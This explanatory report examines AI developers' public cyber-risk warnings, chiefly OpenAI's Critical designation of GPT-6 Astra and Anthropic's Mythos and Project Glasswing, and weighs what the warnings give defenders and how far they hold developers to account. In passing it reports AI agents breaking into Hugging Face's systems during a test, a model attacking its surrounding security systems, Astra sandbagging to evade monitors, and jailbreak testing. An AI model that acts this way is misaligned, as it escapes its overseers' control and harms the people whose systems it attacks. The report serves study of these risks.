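# Public cyber-risk warnings by AI developers: what they are for and how far they can be relied on

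## What a developer's cyber-risk warning says and how it is reached

A public cyber-risk warning is a statement by an AI developer that one of its models, released or still in development, has or may have a stated level of ability to support or carry out cyberattacks. The levels come from safety frameworks, which are company policies that set out in advance what a model must be able to do to reach each level (the capability thresholds) and which safeguards, such as restricted access or misuse detection, the developer promises to apply at that level. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its first framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the levels in it. By the summer of 2026 its models were near those levels, and the company was delaying a release and pausing training runs because of its own findings.

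Some people value developers' cyber-risk warnings as early notice for those who defend computer systems, and others value them as a written record that lets outsiders hold a developer to its promises. Sceptics call them advertising or think them a poor substitute for government tests. To support any of these views, people need to know what a warning claims and what evidence it rests on. OpenAI's statements about its model Astra are the fullest case so far.

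### The Astra statements

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI published a notice about its unreleased model Astra. The night before, the company had concluded from expert assessments and internal tests over the previous few days that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", in the words of OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the higher of the two levels on OpenAI's cyber scale. The company had placed earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level, High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that acts through software tools), and said it would work with government agencies to test it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official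 said the company had told the administration of the delay voluntarily.

Eleven days later, on 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described Astra in nearly the same terms, citing "preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" the Critical threshold. It added that OpenAI had slowed training. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. OpenAI said it did so because of the evidence on Astra and an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that break-in.

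Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had written that "we have determined that Astra models may have a critical level" of cyber capability. Fortune overstated this by omitting "may" and by describing a capability as a risk, which is a separate matter.

On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It also judged that the safeguards around Astra reduced the risk of severe harm far enough for release. Two days later, and 27 days after its "cannot rule out" statement, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the level in its *Safety overview* (2026) and published a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's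 tests, risks and safeguards.

### What High and Critical mean

The labels High and Critical come from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). It covers biological and chemical abilities, cyber abilities, and the ability to speed up AI research. In each area OpenAI is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic losses that run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches High when its abilities significantly increase the risk of such harm through existing routes. It reaches Critical when they bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

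The cyber versions of these definitions use several terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system should not allow. An exploit is working code, or a method, that makes use of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system has extra layers of defence, so an attacker usually has to combine several vulnerabilities to take it over.

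A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to running cyber operations at scale, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The zero-day condition is that a model with tools can find unknown flaws and build working exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human intervention. The whole-attack condition is that a model can devise a novel strategy against hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

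OpenAI says it emphasises novelty because attacks that exploit new flaws or use new methods are scarce and hard to predict, and so generally the most serious. A High model lets people do more of the existing kinds of hacking with less labour, whereas a Critical one produces attacks that defenders have had no chance to prepare for. When OpenAI applied the Critical definition in September 2026, it restated both conditions in almost the same words, so it had not changed the definition to fit the model.

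The threshold is still vague. OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" or which ones are "critical systems". "All severity levels" could mean that a model must handle the most severe flaws as well as minor ones, or only that flaws of any severity count. When OpenAI announced the designation, it used a looser paraphrase, saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that a skilled operator sets up, points at a target and checks occasionally fits that paraphrase, but it is much less clear whether it fits "without human intervention".

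### From test to decision

Under the framework, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using its most powerful settings and the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company still treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out.

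Every model within the framework's scope goes through automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model has crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders from several departments. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", the company's term for slower work such as attempts by human experts, consultations and studies by outside parties. No score determines the decision by itself, because the framework provides for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including the quality of the tests.

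If the model is found to have crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the residual risk, meaning the likelihood and size of the harm that remains. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee. For a High model, all this must happen before release. For a Critical model, OpenAI also requires adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release, so the August notice dealt mostly with isolation and monitoring inside the company.

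Outsiders can supply evidence at several points in this process, but the model's developer weighs the evidence and assigns the label.

### The evidence for Astra

Many automated hacking tests consist of capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained exercises that a model either passes, by retrieving a hidden string of text, or fails. ExploitBench, the benchmark that OpenAI cited for Astra, is finer-grained. It measures how far a model gets from a flaw to a full exploit, according to the *System Card* (2026) that OpenAI's rival Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model.

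Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence of its ability than it looks. ExploitBench uses flaws that are already public, so Astra's training data may have included descriptions of them, and perhaps finished exploits, a problem researchers call contamination. A perfect score also doesn't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the hardest item.

To deal with the contamination, OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. These flaws were disclosed more recently, between June and August 2026 according to the test's name. Astra achieved arbitrary code execution, the ability to run code of the attacker's choosing, much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it generated far less text. The test guards well against memorised answers, but it is a poor measure of breadth because it has only 20 flaws,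 each worth five percentage points, and all of them are in one program.

As a by-product of the exercise, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain, a series of exploits in which each one opens the way to the next. This was the more telling result, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had published. OpenAI said it was reporting both flaws to the maintainers.

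Astra went further in expert-led trials against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a complete attack chain for the browser. When the browser opened a prepared web page, the attack escaped the sandbox, the sealed compartment in which browsers run untrusted code, and ran commands on the computer itself. Astra also found several flaws in the operating system and combined them to turn an ordinary user account into root, the account with full control. These working exploits for previously unknown flaws in hardened software come close to what the zero-day condition describes.

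It is difficult to judge from outside how close the model came to the threshold. In the post, OpenAI did not name either product or say how many attempts were made, how long the work took or how much the experts steered. The amount of steering matters because the threshold requires the model to work without human help. One JavaScript engine, one browser and one operating system also fall some way short of "many" critical systems, unless they count as samples of a general ability, as OpenAI seems to have treated them. Nearly all of the evidence concerns the zero-day condition. The natural test of whole attacks is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a tester must chain many steps into a complete attack, but OpenAI reported no cyber range results in the September post. The designation may still be right, but readers cannot derive it from the published results and have to trust the judgement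 of the people who saw the rest.

OpenAI obtained its benchmark results for Astra using the permissions of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work, rather than ordinary users' settings. The results therefore measure what the model is able to do but give little idea of what a member of the public could get it to do.

Tests of this kind may also underestimate a model's skill, because the model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. Since the researchers had set up those trials to provoke evasion, the result shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so habitually. Sandbagging hardly matters for the Critical finding, because a model cannot fake a working exploit. It matters much more for any later report that a model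 fell short of a threshold, since the model could have hidden its skill.

### Forecasts, provisional warnings and designations

A developer can issue a warning at several stages, and the stage determines what would count as being wrong.

A forecast concerns models that do not exist yet or that the developer has not fully tested. OpenAI made one in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology, and another in December 2025 about the cyber abilities of upcoming models. A forecast is wrong if the models do not reach the predicted level.

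The notice of 7 August was a provisional warning, which concerns an actual model but leaves its level open. The phrase "cannot rule out" reverses the usual burden of proof, because it is correct whenever the tests fail to show that the model is below the line. It would have been correct even if Astra had turned out to be only High. A provisional warning is therefore easy to get right, and its value is that it comes early. This fits the rule in the OpenAI framework that work on safeguards starts once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. The formal finding on Astra came 25 days after the notice.

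When developers are unsure whether a model has reached a risk level, they can also apply that level's safeguards without asserting that it has. OpenAI describes a model it deployed in February 2026 as the first that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. Similarly, Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether its models pass a certain threshold in biology, so it assumes as a precaution that they do. Counting such cases as confirmed dangers would make the total too high.

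A developer that issues a designation, such as the one of 1 September, commits to the claim that the model meets the definition. Outside tests can support or undermine this claim more directly than they can the other statements.

### Capability and residual risk

All of the statements so far concern capability, meaning what a model could do if safeguards are left out of account. A residual-risk rating instead estimates how much harm is likely with the safeguards in place. OpenAI could therefore call Astra Critical on 1 September and release it on 3 September without contradicting itself.

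OpenAI based the residual judgement on different evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI added classifiers, monitoring and limits on who could use the model's most advanced cyber functions. Astra's capability level would still have been Critical if it had refused every jailbreak.

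Evidence that a model will not do harm can also need qualifying after it is published. On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The caveat is needed because an argument that a model will not do harm has to cover situations that nobody has tested, whereas one working browser exploit is enough to prove that a model can produce one.

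Anthropic addresses the two questions in largely separate documents. The system card it publishes with each model concentrates on what the model can do. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report covering its models together. In the first report, in February 2026, it explained that these reports go beyond the analysis in the system cards. In the second, of 14 August 2026, it raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating was still "very low" in June, when Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 because its summary mistakenly gave "low".

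The change made headlines, including Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In its September system card, Anthropic attributed the new rating to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests, rather than to a jump in ability. The company thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

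An account of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, sets out how Anthropic builds the rating. For each type of misalignment the company multiplies three factors, which come to roughly this:

risk = likelihood of the misbehaviour × harm it would do × chance that nobody stops it in time

Anthropic rates the first factor high and the other two low for kinds of misbehaviour it has already seen. The product of the three can therefore stay low even if a model misbehaves from time to time. It can also rise without any change in the model's abilities if the developer loses confidence in its monitoring.

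The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report's security content, counts a second category as having worsened, known chemical and biological weapons. The cause here was a lapse in safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that for eleven months Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without those filters.

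*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the report's threat models as misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misuse for hacking is not among them, so when Anthropic rates a catastrophic risk as "low", the rating does not cover the danger that criminals will use its Claude models to break into computers. Anthropic deals with that danger on another scale in its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document through which it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

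Anthropic's September release shows that a model's cyber abilities can far exceed those available to most of its users. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic reserves direct access to Mythos for vetted users. Everyone else gets Fable, where classifiers look for potentially harmful cyber requests and, on most interfaces, pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, although Anthropic does let all users search source code for flaws. Anthropic judged its safeguards extremely difficult, but not impossible, to get around. A hospital or bank that wants to know what an anonymous attacker can use today would therefore learn more from tests of Opus 4.8 and the classifiers than from tests of the underlying model.

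### Why the labels do not match across companies

Anthropic's compliance framework has two cyber tiers. The table lists them beside OpenAI's levels, with definitions from the OpenAI framework and the Anthropic system card.

| Level | What the model can do | What people still do | Example, early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, *or* automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Not specified | GPT-5.6 Sol |
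| OpenAI, Critical | Builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, *or* plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets | Nothing (zero-days); set a general goal (whole attacks) | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Gives meaningful technical help in active operations that use known techniques | Supply input that large operations depend on | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Conducts operations completely and autonomously, *with* novel offensive capability and adaptive persistence | Nothing | No released model |

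Anthropic published its system card on 1 September 2026, the same day that OpenAI designated Astra. The two documents do not show that OpenAI's model stood a full level above Anthropic's, because the companies define their levels differently. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in either of two ways, one of which is skill with zero-days. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires a model to combine full autonomy, new offensive capability, and the ability to adapt and keep a foothold in a system under attack. A model that found and exploited unknown flaws unaided, but needed people to run a long campaign, would be Critical on OpenAI's scale and could remain in Tier 1 on Anthropic's. The lower levels differ as well, since Anthropic's Tier 1 begins at useful help with known techniques and OpenAI's High requires automation.

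Developers may also mean different things by "novel". OpenAI counts an operation as novel if it uses a new zero-day. Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability" from Mythos 5.1, its strongest released model at cyber tasks, but it is unclear from Anthropic's definition of the tier whether a new flaw found by familiar methods would count.

The levels also carry different consequences. OpenAI has duties at the Critical level while a model is still in development. Anthropic uses its tiers to decide which protections a model needs before broad release, but it does not wait for a model to change tier before adding protections. It judged that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to Tier 2 and added protections based on the test results alone.

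The rating words are also misleading, because developers use them differently. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls all its thresholds "critical capability levels", so "critical" there does not indicate a particular degree of severity. OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" from its scale in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions, whereas Anthropic uses "low" to describe the risk that remains after safeguards. A table listing one rating word for each company would therefore mix at least two different quantities.

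Shared tests are a more reliable basis for comparing developers' warnings than shared vocabulary. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran ExploitBench on the models they presented in September. But OpenAI tested Astra with Daybreak Blue access and Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off, so part of any gap between their scores could come from the different set-ups.

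## The case that warnings give defenders and governments time to prepare

Developers argue that warnings give people time to repair their systems before criminals get hold of a dangerous capability. In its notice on Astra, OpenAI said it wanted to be open with the public and security specialists about a possible shift in what models can do. It added that models like Astra should help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them.

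The argument begins with the overlap between attack and defence, since a model that can find a program's weak point can help people fix the program or break into it. Anthropic did not set out to train Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April 2026, to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, written for the company by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), attributes the skill to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching.

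If that is right, rivals who build better coding models will end up with the same hacking skill, whether they want it or not. In Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, the company expected many other developers to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. On this view no single company can stop the capability from spreading. It can only give defenders a head start, which should work like this:

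1. A developer announces that a model has, or may soon have, a certain ability.
2. Organisations that write or run software move security up their list of priorities.
3. They find flaws, often with the help of AI models, write fixes and get users to install them.
4. The ability becomes widely available, and attackers who try it find fewer flaws left to use.

If the ability spreads before users have installed the fixes, the warning may have been accurate and still have done little good.

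Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash. Security specialists once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but now use them as a standard defensive tool. The comparison is limited, because a fuzzer only finds crashes and a person still has to write the exploit. Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for holding it back, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic itself says attackers could have the advantage for a while before defenders do, and the warnings are meant for that period.

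### OpenAI's forecast of December 2025

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI forecast that its coming models might reach the High level in cybersecurity. Its main evidence, given in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), was that scores on capture-the-flag tasks had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and said it was planning as though each new model could be High.

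Two scores from two different models are weak evidence of a trend, and a second 49-point rise in three months was impossible because the scale stops at 100. The forecast rested mostly on OpenAI's knowledge of what it was building, which outsiders could not check.

OpenAI also explained that High would mean a model that could develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. This is more concrete than its Preparedness Framework and more useful to a security team. But the zero-day part sounds closer to the framework's description of Critical than of High, so a reader could have prepared for a stronger model than the one that came.

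Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported that OpenAI had not said when the first High model would arrive or what type of model it would be. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the main concern was the models' ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible. He added that any defended environment would catch such attacks "pretty easily", so a well-run security team could reasonably have concluded that it had little to change.

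OpenAI repeated the forecast with its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which it rated below High while expecting models to cross that threshold "in the near future". It launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) called this the first launch that the company was treating as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful and wrote that the model "hits" High, as Fortune (2026) reported. The forecast came true in the sense that OpenAI acted on it, but it remained unclear whether GPT-5.3-Codex could do what the December post described.

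### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic went further on 7 April 2026, when it announced a model called Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations would get access through a programme, also called Project Glasswing, whose stated purpose was to use the model's abilities for defence before similar abilities spread.

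Anthropic named eleven launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners were to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

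Some defenders had notice before the public date of 7 April, because many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Outsiders had also learned of it by accident when a draft blog post leaked through a badly configured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft predicted a wave of models that would outpace defenders.

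Other defenders had much less time to prepare. Anthropic's first group contained few providers of power, water or healthcare. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including many from those industries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. One week later Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. In October it moved Glasswing members into a wider scheme that has three levels of access and accepts applications from security teams.

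### The open letter of August 2026

The broadest warning came on 27 August 2026, 20 days after OpenAI's notice on Astra and a week before the model's release. In OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories wrote that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. They named hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure as at risk.

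More than 100 organisations signed the warning, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, banks, insurers and security vendors, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). TechInformed later counted more than 150, including Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into during a test.

The signatories asked every organisation to treat cyber defence with the urgency of a live incident and to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. Where a patch would interrupt an essential service, they recommended other protective measures. They wanted security companies to give infrastructure operators hands-on help, and governments to pay for defence at services that lack the staff or budget. They asked AI developers to provide access, money, training and "credible threat assessments".

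Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summed up the letter as a warning that organisations have only months to prepare. The signatories gave no deadline and did not identify any product or flaw that needed attention. Their letter works as an appeal for money and management time, but a technician would find little new in it.

### How much notice defenders received

The dates of the three warnings that led to a particular release give the following intervals. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported the release date, and *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described the release's limits.

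| Warning | Release | Notice | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecast, 10 December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 57 days | First model treated as High, with advanced cyber functions for vetted users |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 63 days | Model of the same class, with cybersecurity requests passed to the older Claude Opus 4.8 |
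| Astra notice, 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 27 days | Critical model, with limits on its most advanced cyber functions |

These intervals run from a warning to a release, and attackers may gain the capability before or after the release. Defenders probably had more than 63 days' notice of Mythos-class hacking, because Anthropic blocked cybersecurity tasks in Fable 5, so the release did not give attackers those skills as long as the block held. If Anthropic's forecast about its rivals was right, the capability would spread between December 2026 and June 2027, 8 to 14 months after the announcement.

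Organisations patch slowly by comparison. The 2026 edition of telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations and the flaws that CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, listed because attackers were already using them. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch such a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. They fully patched only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. Since most were never fully patched, the median presumably covers only those that were, and the typical flaw takes longer than 43 days.

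The Astra notice was almost exactly four weeks, 16 days shorter than that median. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives figures from Qualys, a security company that supplied data for the study. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw in 2025, 35% of the affected installations were still open to attack. About 9% stayed open with no repair expected.

The other two intervals are less adequate than they look, because these figures concern known flaws, most of which already have a patch. With a new flaw, somebody must first find it, confirm it and tell the maintainers, who must then write the fix. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. Adding Verizon's 43 days for installation gives 57 days, which equals the notice OpenAI gave in December and leaves no time to find the flaw. The sum is rough, since it combines an average with a median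 from different sets of flaws. The software industry's convention allows even more time, with finders usually giving maintainers 90 days before they publish a flaw.

Project Glasswing directly tests the third link in the chain. In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), a progress report published on 22 May, 45 days after the project was announced, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches odd, suspected "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic's explanation was that most reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers patch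 without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded.

Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Anthropic said that customers of its code-scanning product had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model, partly because they did not depend on volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. These results support the claim that AI helps defenders, but they are weaker evidence that warnings do, because these organisations had a capable model to work with. Anthropic also credited Glasswing with prompting many others to check their code using public models. That would be an effect of the announcement itself, but the company did not say how many had done so or what they had fixed.

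### Notice that comes too late or says too little

Advance notice is useless to defenders if attackers already have the capability, and for some kinds of attack they had much of it before the warnings of 2026. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers were using AI to cut the time they need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Its data are from 2025 and predate the latest models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reported that people were getting more hacking ability out of existing models by adding better supporting software and computing time, so safeguards "cannot wait for a single future threshold". A warning tied to a threshold will miss such gradual gains.

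Developers may also learn of a jump in capability only shortly before everyone else does. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its best model was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which favors defenders. Within a month, that assessment no longer held because of Mythos Preview.

However, the length of the notice is partly the developer's choice. OpenAI released Astra after 27 days and could have waited longer. A developer can reply that waiting longer achieves nothing once a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This is a fair reply if such a release is weeks away, but not if it is a year away. Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 12 months at least gave outsiders a basis for judging that argument.

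A warning gives organisations a reason to act now on basic security measures that they already knew about but may have neglected for years. Anthropic advised organisations to install updates sooner, require more than a password at login and keep thorough logs, and admitted that none of this was new. The advice still has value. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, and recommended much the same basics.

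The patching figures make it doubtful that a lack of urgency is the main obstacle. According to Abbasi, the median time to close a single affected installation held steady at 9 days in 2025. The backlog grew because the number of affected installations had risen from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Qualys sells tools for automating this work, so it has an interest in concluding that manual patching has reached its limit, but the figures still suggest that defenders lack capacity more than they lack warnings. Early notice could still help if it persuaded management to pay for more staff and automation, though these would usually take longer than two months to have an effect.

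Governments also need longer than the warnings have given them. On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous class of flaws within three days, partly because AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and it cited Verizon's figure of 43 days. It gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December, to meet the new deadlines, nearly three times the longest interval in the table. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

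A warning can help attackers too. Carlini and colleagues described how they searched for flaws, including a prompt that made one simple request and a way to rank files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Anyone could try the same method with a weaker public model. Patches also expose users who haven't installed them, because a patch shows where the flaw was. Given only a flaw's public reference number and the change that repaired it, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits unaided, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

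Anthropic withheld details of the more than 99% of flaws that had no patch yet from the public, while giving the useful details privately to the maintainers. For some of these flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that do not reveal a document's contents but let anyone check later that the document existed and has not changed. Anthropic promised to publish the documents no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw. This limits what attackers learn, but it also makes the public warning hard to verify and gives most readers nothing specific to fix.

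### Why developers pair a warning with restricted release

Developers answer the complaint that warnings alone achieve little by pointing out that they also restrict release. A public warning reaches everyone but provides no new tool. Restricted release gives the tool to organisations whose software many others run, so a fix at Microsoft or in the Linux kernel protects people outside the programme. It also keeps the model away from most attackers in the meantime. Without the restriction, the announcement of Mythos Preview would have advertised a hacking tool that anyone could use.

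The arrangement favours the organisations that are given access. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had then given access to about 200 organisations. The rest had to rely on public models, general advice and patches from the organisations with access, and they still had to install those patches themselves.

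In April OpenAI opened its own programme more widely, to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most thoroughly vetted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred to check identities and monitor use. Wider access lets more defenders start sooner, but it also gives impostors more chances to get past the checks.

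Three days after the Astra notice, OpenAI extended access again, letting security firms and consultancies use its models on behalf of customers, who do not get the models themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) acknowledged that a report of a flaw protects no one until somebody works out which systems it affects and fixes them. A hospital without security staff could in principle hire such a firm, but it would have had 24 days to find the money, sign a contract and finish the repairs before Astra's release.

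## The case that published risk levels hold developers to their commitments

A warning that gives defenders too little time can still hold the company that issues it to its commitments. OpenAI published what it would do about a Critical model more than a year before it gave Astra that label. Once it applied the label, anyone could compare what it did with what it had promised. People who value warnings for this reason care more about the duties that come with a label than about what the label reveals about hacking.

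Published risk levels can hold developers to their commitments only if the thresholds are clear enough for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed one, and the promises are definite. Developers must also publish enough to show whether they kept their promises, and face consequences if they did not. In 2026 AI developers published a lot, but many of their promises were loose and most of the legal penalties were small for companies of their size.

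### What the Critical label obliged OpenAI to do

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level. It must also have adequate safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI requires extra protection even before a model reaches Critical if it forecasts that the model will do so.

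OpenAI's promise to halt was incomplete. In 2025 it had not yet specified the safeguards for the Critical level, and it said it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. In effect, it promised to stop until OpenAI itself had decided what was needed.

| Promise for a Critical model | What OpenAI reported in 2026 | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards | Paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work, restarted a large training run on 28 August | The dates, but not exactly which work went on |
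| Adequate safeguards during development | Isolation, network controls, wider monitoring | Very little |
| Adequate safeguards before release | More refusals, misuse detection, limits on advanced functions | Test results, but no pass mark |
| Publish tests, reasons and safeguards | System card at release | The document itself |

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development but never said that it had stopped all work on the model, and it restarted the large training run four days before it announced the Critical finding. Its promise to halt development can be read leniently or strictly. OpenAI made the formal finding only on 1 September and had the new safeguards in place by then, so on the lenient reading it acted sooner than it had to. The strict reading is that the promise covers all development, and that OpenAI kept working on a model it already suspected of being Critical.

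It is also unclear how much of the slowdown was due to the framework. Axios reported in August that the framework required OpenAI to slow down, but OpenAI also gave its agents' recent break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for the two-week pause. It might well have paused after the break-in even without a framework.

OpenAI explained in September what safeguards for a Critical model must do. They must stop malicious users from building exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems and from carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets. They must also detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. The company published test results but no minimum score for the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have held the model back at 80%.

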